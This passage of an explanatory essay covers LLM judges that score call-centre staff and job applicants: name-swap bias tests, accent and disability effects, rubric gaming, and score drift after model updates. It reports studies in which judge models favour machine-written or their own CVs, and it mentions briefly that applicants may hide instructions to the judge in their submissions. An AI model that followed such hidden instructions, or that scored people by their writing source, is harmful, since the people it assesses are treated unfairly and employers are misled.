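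The difference between those cases has a large effect on pay. Suppose every question on the rubric behaved like the lopsided one, and the firm paid a bonus for averaging 80 per cent. A man who averaged 82 would get the bonus, while an equally good woman would average about 77 and miss it every month. With an even split, the grader would still misjudge some calls, but neither of them would lose out in the long run.

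The score difference has the same weakness. If one call scores 80 as Michael's and 74 as Michelle's, and another call scores the reverse, the average absolute difference is 6 points, though neither name has an advantage. An employer should therefore count the flips in each direction and subtract one count from the other. With 68 flips, luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 43 to 25 only about 4 per cent of the time, so a test on 1,000 calls could detect a gap of roughly two percentage points.

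The alteration must also change only one thing. The paper's example of a gender swap replaces Michael with Priya, which also changes the apparent ethnicity.

Some flips may be correct. One of the study's questions asks whether the call handler matched the customer's tone, and the judge is instructed to mark down robotic or overly formal speech. If the researchers make a handler more formal and the judge then answers no, it has followed the rubric. But formality shouldn't count towards whether a problem was solved, so an employer could reasonably call a flip on that question bias and a flip on tone good grading. The employer therefore needs separate flip rates for each question.

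### Names on job applications

Researchers have tested CVs in this way for much longer than they have tested calls. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a field experiment titled "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" Language models make such experiments easier to run, because researchers don't have to send applications or wait for employers to respond.

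*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 13 models on 24,024 pairs of CVs that differed by race and 48,048 that differed by gender. It measures the callback gap, which for gender is the percentage of men who get a yes minus the percentage of women who do. Unlike a flip rate, the callback gap shows which group is favoured. Tests of this size can also detect small gaps. If the two CVs got different verdicts in 5 per cent of 24,024 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.3 points. No single recruiter would notice a gap that small, but it could affect thousands of people if a tool screened a million applications.

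*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews experiments that swap names and finds that their results conflict over which groups models favour. One found that models preferred white women's names, another found bias against men in CV scoring, and a third found that models gave less favourable advice to people whose names suggested they were women or from a minority.

The same review describes a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks that should worry any employer relying on a short instruction to be fair. Such instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. If 30 per cent of men got an interview, a 12-point gap would mean that 42 per cent of equally qualified women did.

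Other attempts to reduce bias through instructions have had mixed results. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name*, telling models to be fair reduced disability bias in one study but only hid bias in another. A test that uses a bare CV and a one-line request may therefore be a very poor guide to bias in a working system, where the model also reads a job description, the firm's values and a page of instructions.

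Studies disagree about the direction of bias partly because they ask models to do different things. A model can score a CV, decide whether to interview the applicant, or suggest what salary to ask for. One of the experiments in the review found much more bias in salary advice than in answers to test questions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model several hiring questions about CVs that differ only in the name, because bias can show up in the answers to one question but not another.

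The wording of a job advertisement can also affect scores. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) concludes from its survey of earlier work that higher scores for women are widespread among current models. But it also describes an experiment in which advertisements for male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT's assessments of candidates followed the same gendered pattern. The same model might favour women at one employer and men at another only because their advertisements are worded differently.

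Studies also signal identity in different ways. *HALF* (2025) tests models on 500 pairs of real job advertisements and anonymised CVs from a technology jobs site, adding an opening phrase such as "Arab female software engineer with...". A model trained to avoid discrimination may react to such a blunt label but not to a first name. Names can suggest age, class or nationality as well as gender, so studies that use different lists of names may not be measuring the same thing.

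Unlike many experiments, *HALF* also includes a neutral version of each CV, with no sign of gender or ethnicity. If women get 42 per cent and men 30, a neutral result of 30 would suggest that the model is giving women a bonus, while 42 would suggest that it is penalising men.

Some gaps now favor groups that have usually faced discrimination, possibly because developers overcorrected when they trained models not to mark down women and Black applicants. A man who loses an interview because of his name has as good a complaint as a woman in the same position. An employer can't infer the direction of its model's bias from published averages, so it should run the test with its own model, advertisements and instructions.

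Deleting names from CVs would help, but a women's football team, a mosque's youth club or a degree from Lagos can reveal much the same information. Some of these details may also be relevant. Running the youth club is experience of organising people, so an employer that deletes it to protect the applicant could lower their score.

### A preference for machine-written CVs

Who or what wrote a CV can affect its score as much as the name on it. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour text they wrote themselves. They took 2,245 CVs written by people before generative AI was in wide use and had seven models rewrite each one. The models then judged their own versions against the human originals and other models' versions.

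Self-preference over the human CVs ranged from 67 to 82 per cent in the major models. This measure is probably the gap between how often a model chose its own version and how often it chose the human one, so a model that chose its own 90 times in 100 and the human one 10 times would score 80. If the measure were simply the share of comparisons that the model's own version won, a score below 50 would mean that the model preferred the other version, yet the study counts a score of 28 per cent as a preference for a model's own text.

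Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own CVs. If people who wrote their own had a 10 per cent chance, applicants who used the model would have a 12 to 16 per cent chance. The disadvantage was largest in fields such as accounting, sales and finance, and smaller in agriculture and the arts. No real employer took part, and a recruiter who read the CVs properly might undo some of the effect.

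These comparisons assume that the two CVs are equally good. Each new version is based on a real CV, so both describe the same career. But the wording differs, and clearer wording may deserve a higher score, particularly for a job that involves writing. The researchers therefore controlled for content quality, and the bias of the five larger models still exceeded 65 per cent.

That control is convincing only if it accounted for everything a good recruiter would value, because any improvement it missed would be counted as self-preference. The paper cites research by Wiles and others in which an algorithm's help with CVs improved the writing and led to more people being hired, so employers may well value better writing too.

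The comparisons between models are more revealing, because models polished both CVs. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own versions by 69 per cent over Llama 3.3's and by 28 per cent over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had one of the strongest preferences for its own versions over human CVs, at more than 80 per cent, but it did not consistently prefer its own text to other models'. "Self-preference" therefore seems the wrong name for GPT-4o's bias. It apparently favoured a way of writing that several models share, which may be partly better and partly just familiar. Crupi and colleagues found a similar pattern in code.

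People who write their own CVs are at a disadvantage whether the judge favours only its own text or machine-written text in general. An employer could counter the first bias by screening with a model that few applicants use, but switching models won't help with the second.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. They instructed the judge to ignore where a CV came from and consider only its substance, and they took a majority vote between the judge and smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. Across the models used as judges, these remedies reduced the preference for their own writing over human CVs by 17 to 63 per cent. Even the largest reduction would leave a bias of 80 at about 30.

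Suppose the main judge picks the machine-written CV 90 per cent of the time, and two small models each choose at random. A majority vote of the three then picks the machine-written CV 70 per cent of the time, which halves the gap between the two CVs from 80 points to 40. But random votes would dilute the main judge's good decisions just as much as its biased ones. The small models need to be competent as well as less biased, and an employer should check the vote's accuracy before trusting it.

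The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Applicants can also game such a preference. An employer can easily repeat the experiment to test its own judge for bias. It can take CVs from before 2022, have several current models rewrite them without adding facts, and see whether the judge scores the rewrites higher. It should then ask recruiters who don't know which versions are rewrites to score the same CVs. If they prefer the rewrites as strongly as the judge does, the judge may be rewarding clearer writing.

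### Accents and disability

In a call centre, the AI judge reads a transcript made by speech-recognition software, so some people may lose marks because of the software's mistakes. The usual measure of these is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate was 11.2 per cent for the real calls that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used, so a typical call would have contained a couple of hundred errors. One call handler's line came out as "okay and the person was on his scam".

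The paper gives no breakdown by accent, and an average like this could hide a large difference. If four-fifths of call handlers had an error rate of 8 per cent and the rest had a rate of 24 per cent, the overall rate would still be 11.2 per cent.

Transcription errors would most affect checks for exact phrases, such as the "Have a nice day" that Amazon's software can look for. If both groups said the phrase on every call and errors struck each word independently, the software would transcribe all four words correctly 72 per cent of the time for the first group and 33 per cent for the second. The real gap would probably be smaller, because speech-recognition software tends to do well on stock phrases. A language model can also often infer what a garbled sentence meant, which is a good reason not to require exact words.

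Swapping names in a transcript can't reveal this problem, because both versions contain the same transcription errors. A counterfactual test for accent has to start with audio. An employer could have people with different accents read the same script, run the recordings through the whole system and compare the scores. Or it could take real calls, have someone correct the transcripts by hand, and grade each call from both versions. If the corrections raise one handler's average by six points and a colleague's by one, speech recognition errors had lowered the first handler's average by five points more than the colleague's. Correcting even 20 calls per person would take many hours, but the employer could begin with people whose scores are low although their customers seem satisfied.

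To test for disability bias, the Observe.AI researchers added lines in which the call handler mentioned some difficulty or an aid such as a screen reader. On the synthetic calls, these lines flipped 8.6 per cent of verdicts on average, slightly more than the 6.9 per cent flipped by trivia about the call. The rate ranged from 2.5 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick to 17.5 per cent for a version of GPT-5 mini.

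Those figures are hard to interpret because the added lines also change the conversation. In one example, the handler says background noise makes it tricky to catch everything and asks for a little more time, and the customer replies kindly. A judge might reasonably see that exchange as good rapport or as a delay. A better comparison would have the handler ask for more time because of a slow computer, which would add a similar exchange without mentioning a disability.

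Mentioning a screen reader also doesn't test what happens to someone whose disability affects their speech. If a call handler stammers, the software may transcribe every repetition, drop words or break a sentence in the wrong place. The researchers prepared versions of calls without "um" and repeated words, which is closer to such a test, but hesitation isn't among their 13 dimensions.

If the rubric asks whether the handler spoke fluently, a handler who stammers would score lower even if the transcript were perfect and the judge answered correctly. A counterfactual test that changes only the name on the call would not detect this bias, because it comes from the question. The employer should remove the question unless fluent speech affects whether clients get the help they need.

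## Raising the score without doing better work

Workers can do little about a judge's bias, but those who know or guess what earns points can try to earn more. Gaming is effort that raises the score without raising the intended value, which is what the employer wants the work to achieve. Suppose a rubric gives call handlers points for showing empathy. A handler who starts saying "I completely understand how you feel" on every call is gaming if the score goes up but callers feel no better treated.

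Improvement raises both the score and the value of the work. A call handler who starts asking callers what they have already tried, and solves more problems as a result, has improved, even if the only motive was a bonus.

People also change what they do because they learn something useful from the rubric. A new handler may not know that the firm wants an identity check before any discussion of the estate. If they read this in the rubric and start doing the check, they are adapting to a fair rule, as the employer intended.

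Workers who protect themselves against a bad rule are harder to tell apart from workers who game the score. The call handler who stayed silent while a widow cried failed the question about condolences. If that handler says "I'm sorry for your loss" next time, the score rises although the call is no better. But the score has gone from too low to about right, whereas gaming produces a score that is too high. A firm that punished both would punish some of its best staff for a fault in its rubric.

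### When a score can reward the real thing

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows that a measure can stay useful when people have a reason to aim for it, if honest work is the easiest way to do well on it. By this result, Goodhart's law, the claim economists often cite that such a measure stops being useful, is too pessimistic.

In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The employer can't see the effort, only some measurable features of the result, which it combines into a score:

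Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢxⱼ)  and  score = Σᵢ βᵢFᵢ

Here xⱼ is the effort spent on activity j, and αⱼᵢ is how much each unit of that effort adds to feature i. The function fᵢ allows for diminishing returns. The employer chooses only the weights, βᵢ.

Suppose the employer wants people to spend their effort on activity j. Whether any weights can achieve this depends on one number:

κⱼ = the smallest possible Σₖ yₖ such that Σₖ αₖᵢyₖ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i

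The y's are nonnegative amounts of activities that together could replace one unit of activity j without lowering any feature. If κⱼ is below 1, a person can switch to this mixture, match every feature and use the leftover effort to raise the score further. They will then put no effort into activity j under any score that rises with the features. κⱼ can't be above 1, because a unit of activity j can always replace itself. If κⱼ equals 1, some set of weights will lead the person to put all their effort into activity j.

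The table applies this to a call centre, with invented numbers adapted from Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of students who can study, cheat in a test or copy their homework.

| Points gained per minute of effort | Transcript score | Callers who don't ring back |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the caller's problem | 2 | 2 |
| Reciting approved phrases | 3 | 0 |
| Discouraging the caller from ringing again | 0 | 3 |

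With only the first two activities and the transcript score, a handler can replace a minute of solving with 40 seconds of reciting. κ is therefore two-thirds, and the employer can't use the score to motivate any problem-solving. A bigger bonus would only lead to more reciting.

Now the employer also measures how many callers don't ring back within a week. Reciting doesn't improve that measure, so κ rises to 1. If returns don't diminish, a minute of solving earns 2β₁ + 2β₂ and a minute of reciting earns 3β₁. Solving earns more if the new measure has more than a third of the total weight.

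Handlers may then learn to game the new measure too, by discouraging callers from ringing again. Each trick now earns 3 points a minute on its own measure, while solving problems earns 2 on each. Matching a minute of solving on both measures takes 40 seconds of each trick, or 80 seconds in total. The employer can therefore still get people to solve problems by giving each measure between a third and two-thirds of the weight. If each trick earned 5 points a minute, matching that minute would take only 48 seconds in total, and no weights would work.

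Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any scoring rule in which better features never lower the score can encourage honest work, a weighted sum can too. An employer therefore can't fix a bad set of measures with a more complex formula. It needs a measure that improves with honest work but not with the tricks, or a judge that gives the tricks fewer points. An LLM might be such a judge if it can tell when a handler is reciting.

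The earlier distortion model estimates how much an employer loses from a badly weighted score, while this model shows when an employer can't get the work it wants. This model assumes that people care only about the score and that the employer knows how effort turns into points. Many handlers would rather solve a problem than recite a phrase, so real employers can get the work they want in more cases than the model suggests.

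### What people do when AI will assess them

People present themselves differently when they expect AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found this across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of whom imagined or made some kind of application. Those who expected AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a person.

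One study also asked some people who expected no assessment to describe themselves. On a seven-point scale of how analytically they approached tasks, they averaged 5.42. Those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected AI averaged 5.85. People seem to present themselves as slightly more analytical to a human assessor, and more so to an AI one.

The differences are small, but they can matter near a cut-off. If a firm accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 per cent of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them would have moved above 6 on a second attempt anyway, because people's answers to a questionnaire vary each time. The cut-off of 6 was only an example, though the researchers say other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

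In another study, Goergen and colleagues had 1,789 people compete for places in a research pool by ranking eight attributes, four of them analytical. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first and 26 if they all come last. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

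None of these people had seen a rubric, and they mostly guessed that AI values analysis over feeling. The effect reversed when the researchers asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. A wrong guess could hurt both applicants and employers. A care home that used an LLM judge to look for warmth would receive colder applications from warm people and would reject some of them.

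Telling applicants that AI would handle the early stages but a person would make the final decision reduced the effect without removing it. Employers often tell applicants this for other reasons.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) used a task that is closer to a job than describing yourself is. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, and told each person that either ChatGPT or a human grader would mark the captions for being interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption in the top 30 per cent for its photograph earned a dollar.

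People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones in less time, averaging 251 characters and 85 seconds per caption, compared with 229 characters and 94 seconds for the others. They also pasted text into 20 per cent of their captions, about twice the rate among people who expected a human grader. Pasting suggests help from another tool, possibly a chatbot. But 26 participants pasted text into nearly every caption, so the whole difference could be due to one group having about ten more of these people than the other.

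People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions may have tried to write what it would score highly, but ChatGPT gave them an average of 6.05 points out of 9, compared with 6.32 for people who expected a human grader. The human graders gave the ChatGPT group slightly higher scores, 5.07 to 4.97.

Almog and colleagues conclude that people produce lower-quality work when they expect an AI judge. They base this on marks from ChatGPT and human graders, which were both lower for that group once adjusted for caption length. That adjustment is debatable because a longer caption often describes more of the picture, so holding length fixed removes credit for something a reader might value. The evidence that people work differently for an AI judge is stronger than the evidence that they work worse.

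It also shows why employers may accept some loss of quality. Grading every caption with ChatGPT cost $11.67 plus a day of programming, compared with $6,480 for three graduate students.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

A tailored cover letter used to take effort, so employers could learn something about the applicant from it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened when that effort was no longer necessary. They examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from 2021 to 2024 on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal.

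The researchers used an LLM judge to measure how well each proposal fitted the job. It answered nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post, and the researchers combined its answers into a score from 0 to 18. Employers never saw these scores, so nobody was trying to raise them. The study therefore shows what would have happened to an employer that had relied on such a score.

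The average proposal score rose 45 per cent, from 5.16 before ChatGPT's release to 7.50 by the spring and summer of 2024. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as a price cut of about $26, on bids that averaged about $149. By 2024 it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. High scores also stopped predicting that a freelancer would complete the job successfully.

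The link between effort and score also changed. Before ChatGPT, a person scored higher on the proposals they spent longer on. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The simulation is an extreme case, since real proposals in 2024 still carried some information about ability. It also leaves out all other effects of AI, such as changes in how much work a freelancer can do in a day.

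Employers did adapt after the same website launched its AI writing tool in April 2023. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used the website's data from around the launch. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, fell by 52 per cent, and by more among employers with recent hiring experience. The correlation between callbacks and the freelancer's past record on the website rose by 22 per cent.

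Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, but the same number of jobs could have gone to different people. Newcomers with no past record lose most when employers stop trusting cover letters, however good they are at the work.

Once most freelancers send tailored letters, one who writes a plain letter looks careless, so using the tool is partly self-protection and not necessarily dishonest. But the effect on the employer is the same as if everyone had set out to game the score.

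### Why writing help can also be good

An earlier experiment points the other way. In 2021, a large online job market randomly offered half of 480,948 new jobseekers software that corrected spelling and grammar and suggested clearer wording in their profiles, which served as CVs. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports that the offer raised a person's chance of being hired by 8 per cent. Employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of 10 for the people offered help and 8.835 for everyone else. If good writing had merely been a sign of ability, the software would have helped weaker people look able, and the employers who hired them would have been disappointed.

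The researchers' results favour a "clarity view", in which good writing helps the employer see the ability that the CV describes, over a "signaling view", in which good writing is itself evidence of ability.

The ratings could easily miss a difference in quality, though. An 8 per cent increase means that about 7 in every 100 people hired from the assisted group would not have been hired without the software. If employers had rated those 7 a point lower, the group's average would have fallen by only about 0.07, which is within the published margin of error. The researchers, however, calculate that they would probably have detected a modest shortfall among the extra hires.

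Both findings can be true because the two tools changed different things. The older software corrected a person's writing but left them to supply the facts. A chatbot can also supply the content, including apparent evidence that the applicant has read and understood the job. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com valued that evidence. Galdin and Silbert found that they would accept a higher price from applicants who tailored their proposals, but found no clear sign that they would do so for more general qualities, such as good English and a professional tone.

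*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) offers a more general explanation. In its model, the quality of a pitch depends on the sender's expertise, effort, luck and the boost that sender gets from AI. The key quantity is the covariance between expertise and boost, which measures whether experts gain more or less from AI than other people do.

Suppose an expert's letter scores 8 points and a non-expert's scores 5. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 3 to the non-expert's, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1, and luck will often put the non-expert ahead. But suppose the expert writes poor English and scores only 5, while the non-expert scores 4. If AI adds 4 points to the expert's letter, because the expert has real knowledge to express, and 1 to the non-expert's, the gap grows from 1 point to 4.

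Cowgill and colleagues had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, and the researchers compared these judgments with the writers' actual expertise. On average, access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent, but it made their judgments of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate.

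Banning AI help would therefore make it harder for an employer to recognise some able applicants. An employer that allows it should give less weight to the letter and more to something a chatbot can't supply, such as a supervised work sample. This may matter even more when the judge is an LLM rather than a recruiter, because some models also give higher scores to machine-written text.

### Calls and code

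There is little direct evidence on how employees respond to an LLM judge. The experiments above involved applicants and paid participants, but a call handler scored by the same judge every day has far more chances to learn what raises the score.

Some evidence predates language models. Almog and colleagues cite a 2002 field experiment in call centres, by Daniel Nagin and three co-authors, in which some workers responded strategically to monitoring, as if weighing the gains from cheating against the risk of getting caught. Software that searched for set phrases made such calculations simple, because a worker who said the phrase got the mark.

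An LLM judge may detect an out-of-place phrase but can still reward fluent writing that has little substance. The well-written scripts that fooled GPT-4o in the Polish legal examination were generated by models, and they weren't written to fool a grader. A handler who has learned to sound confident and caring could benefit from the same weakness.

Avoiding difficult calls would raise a handler's score whatever kind of software did the grading. Suppose a handler averages 90 per cent on routine enquiries and 60 on disputed estates, as in the earlier example, but gets equal numbers of each. The overall average is 75. If the handler finds reasons to transfer half of the disputes to colleagues, and those calls no longer count towards the handler's score, the average rises to 80. The handler's work is no better, and the colleagues' averages fall.

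A handler could also work through the likely questions on a 50-question rubric in order, like a checklist. A manager might see this as thoroughness, but a bereaved client who wanted to know one thing might think the call went on too long. The score would reflect that problem only if the rubric included a question about it.

If an employer counts approved changes, a programmer can raise the score by splitting one change into five. If the employer estimates how many hours the code should have taken to write, the programmer can submit a longer solution than the problem needs, and an AI coding tool will write the extra lines in seconds. But splitting is sometimes good practice because small changes are easier to review, so a rising count doesn't prove that a programmer is gaming the score.

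A flattering description may also raise the score, as it did with one small model that Zhao and colleagues tested. Applicants and programmers can cheat by hiding instructions to the judge in what they submit, and employers should check for this before grading begins.

### When feedback seems to help

Scoring doesn't have to lead to gaming. A study published online in September 2026 in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* tested AI feedback on support staff at an American software company. As Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study*, the researchers built a model that predicts a customer's satisfaction rating from the transcript and features such as interruptions and call length. One group received the usual coaching. Others could also check their predicted ratings on a dashboard each day, and some of them also saw their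 team's average.

Making the feedback available had limited effects overall. Staff who chose to look at it improved, but they improved less if they also saw how they compared with colleagues. The people who looked may have been keener to begin with, so the result doesn't show that compulsory feedback would work.

It also can't distinguish improvement from gaming, because the measure of performance was the model's own prediction. A handler who learned to sound like someone with satisfied customers would have scored higher even if customers were no happier. Actual customer ratings would have helped to distinguish the two.

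*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from a study of about 150 call handlers and more than 180,000 calls at a European financial company in 2023. Trainers had previously picked three calls per handler to discuss at each session. In two of the five teams, they began to receive an analysis of every call from an older kind of language software that sorts speech into preset categories.

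Calls in those teams became about 60 seconds shorter, a fall of roughly a tenth. Newer staff spent less time putting clients on hold to look for help, while experienced staff used fewer filler words. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, though the rise was only marginally significant. If handlers had shortened calls by rushing people, satisfaction would probably have fallen.

Several features of the scheme left little room for gaming. The company assigned incoming calls at random, so handlers couldn't pick easy ones. Handlers had no direct access to the data and learned about it only from a trainer, who decided what to discuss. The company used the analysis to guide training. Only two teams received it during the study, so some of the gain might reflect those teams' trainers, but the results suggest that software can help people work better when a coach uses it to see what needs attention.

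### Hide the rubric, or change what it rewards?

Kleinberg and Raghavan note that keeping a rule secret is generally not a robust defence against gaming, because people can work it out by watching its results. This is especially true of a rubric when software grades everything, since a handler who sees scores for 200 calls a month can try a phrase on half of them and compare. Secrecy also favours insiders, because someone with a friend on the quality team will learn the criteria and a new employee will not.

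Applicants have fewer chances to experiment, so secrecy may last longer in hiring. But they will still guess, and Goergen and colleagues' participants guessed in the same direction. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully know the rule or how their own actions affect the result. That describes most applicants better, so an employer has to consider both what the score rewards and what people believe it rewards.

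Hiding the criteria makes gaming harder, but it also prevents honest improvement. A call handler who doesn't know that the firm wants fees explained before the call ends can't decide to do so. Workers also can't effectively appeal against a mark without knowing what it was for. A better compromise is to publish the criteria and their weights, with examples of good and bad work, and keep secret only which calls a person will later listen to in order to check whether handlers are merely reciting the required points.

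Scoring a random selection of published questions doesn't change the choice between tricks and honest effort for someone who cares about their average score. Suppose the employer publishes all 50 questions and scores a random ten on each call. A trick that works on one question now raises the score only a fifth as often, but so does honest effort on that question. Rotation helps if the new questions are ones that nobody could prepare a phrase for, though changing them makes it harder to compare scores from month to month.

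Scoring outcomes is more promising, because a solved problem is harder to fake than a sympathetic sentence. But a handler can still make problems look solved by discouraging callers from ringing back. Outcomes are also noisy. If two handlers each take 200 calls a month, and on average 10 per cent of one's callers ring back and 12 per cent of the other's do, the worse handler will do at least as well as the better one in nearly three months out of ten. An employer can reduce this noise by measuring over a longer period or by judging whole teams, but a team result gives each member less reason to try.

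The employer would also have to assign calls at random or compare only similar ones. For code, it might have to wait much longer for a result.

The simplest remedy is to lower the stakes. If a score only helps a coach choose which calls to discuss, a handler has little to gain from reciting phrases, and a false fail wastes only a few minutes of conversation. The employer loses the extra effort that a bonus might have encouraged, but when κ is below 1, that effort would have gone into the tricks anyway.

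## Drift: the same work, a different grade

A call centre's average score may rise because staff have learned which phrases earn points. It may also rise or fall while staff handle calls exactly as before. Drift is a change over time in the score given to work of the same quality. It has four main causes.

The supplier may change the model. Genesys' *AI-driven quality management scoring and assessment updates* advises customers to validate results after such an update, especially on high-impact or compliance questions.

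Someone may also edit the rubric or the instructions around it, perhaps because supervisors have refined their criteria after hearing more calls. Even a small edit can change scores substantially. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had LLM judges review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The instructions included a sentence stating that most papers are not accepted and telling the judge not to inflate or deflate its scores. Without that sentence, the share of papers rated acceptable was 8 to 21 percentage points higher in the four models tested.

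The work can change too. If a probate firm raises its fees and nobody updates the rubric, the judge may mark correct fee quotes as wrong. New callers may have harder problems, or handlers may start reading out polished replies drafted by an AI tool. Staff may also learn how to score well on the test.

An employer can find out whether the judge has changed by having it grade last year's recordings again. The grades should stay the same if the only changes are new fees, new callers or more practised staff, but they may differ if the judge has a new model or an edited rubric.

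### Why a judge can disagree with itself

Even with the same model and rubric, a judge's verdicts on the same recording can vary at random. This is noise, not drift.

Some noise is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent. It will answer yes 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 69 per cent at 0.5, and it should always answer yes at 0. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1.

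Some variation remains at 0 because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. To three significant figures, 100 plus 0.4 is 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A server handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. A handler's grade can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the server at the time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives this explanation, which comes from Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that a fix has begun to appear in server software.

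The rounding differences are tiny, so they mainly affect close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a call's verdict changes on regrading, the call is probably borderline, and an employer could send it to a person.

Consistency also depends on the model and the task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 gave 94 per cent of AI-written answers the same score three times in a row. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgement three times in only 61 per cent of cases on a set of chatbot conversations.

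An AI grader can be consistently wrong. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found high agreement between repeated gradings of conversations, with kappas of 0.89 to 0.97, and described the scoring patterns as stable, "correct or not".

### What a new model does to the scores

Changing the model can shift scores much more than noise does. Guo compared model versions on papers still under review. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on the national exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested model updates on research proposals. The work and the instructions stayed the same in each comparison below.

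| Change of model | Work graded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 papers | Share rated acceptable fell from 62% to 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 papers | Share rated acceptable fell from 68% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 977 essays | Average fell by 133 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 977 essays | Average fell by 19 points |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 977 essays | Average rose by 125 points |
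| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 220 proposals | 33% landed on the other side of a fixed pass mark |

None of the papers in the table's top two rows moved up. When Guo regraded a smaller set of up to 24 papers with an unchanged model, at most five crossed the acceptance threshold. Telling both versions of Opus that about 30 per cent of papers are accepted still left a gap of 79 points between them.

Newer models aren't always harsher, as Nova shows, and some updates change little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no significant change in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax model. Newer models aren't always better, either. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), models checked written software requirements, and GPT-5.4 caught more faults than GPT-5.1 but wrongly flagged 26 per cent of sound requirements, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-5.1.

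Before blaming an update for changed grades, an employer needs to measure how much grades vary when the same model grades the same work twice. When Zhang and Yang had GPT-5.5 grade the same proposals twice, 18 per cent of the proposals in its top 30 per cent were different the second time. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 27 per cent were different, so most of that change could have happened without an update.

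Users may not know that a model has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to ChatGPT's changing behaviour in 2023, but they compared openly different versions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for unannounced changes by querying 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, none among OpenAI's 19 services. The method detects very small shifts in word probabilities, so many of these changes might not have altered any grades.

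Asking the supplier for a fixed version helps only while that version is available. The provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 midway through the study.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of drift in a system that scores employees. Results from essays and research papers are a poor guide to calls, because the effect of an update depends on the task. After one update, the model Mistral Small gave 93 per cent of research proposals the same score, but it could still tell sound code from code with bugs. Scores for whether the handler stated the fee may well change less than scores for overall quality. Employers that keep recordings could check this by rescoring the same calls after an update.

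### Regrading stored calls

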